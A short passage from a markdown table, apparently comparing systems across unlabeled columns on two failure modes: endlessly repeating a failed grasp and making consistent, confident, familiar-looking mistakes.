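| Endless repetition of a failed grasp | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
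| Consistent, confident and familiar-looking mistake | No | No | No | No | No |
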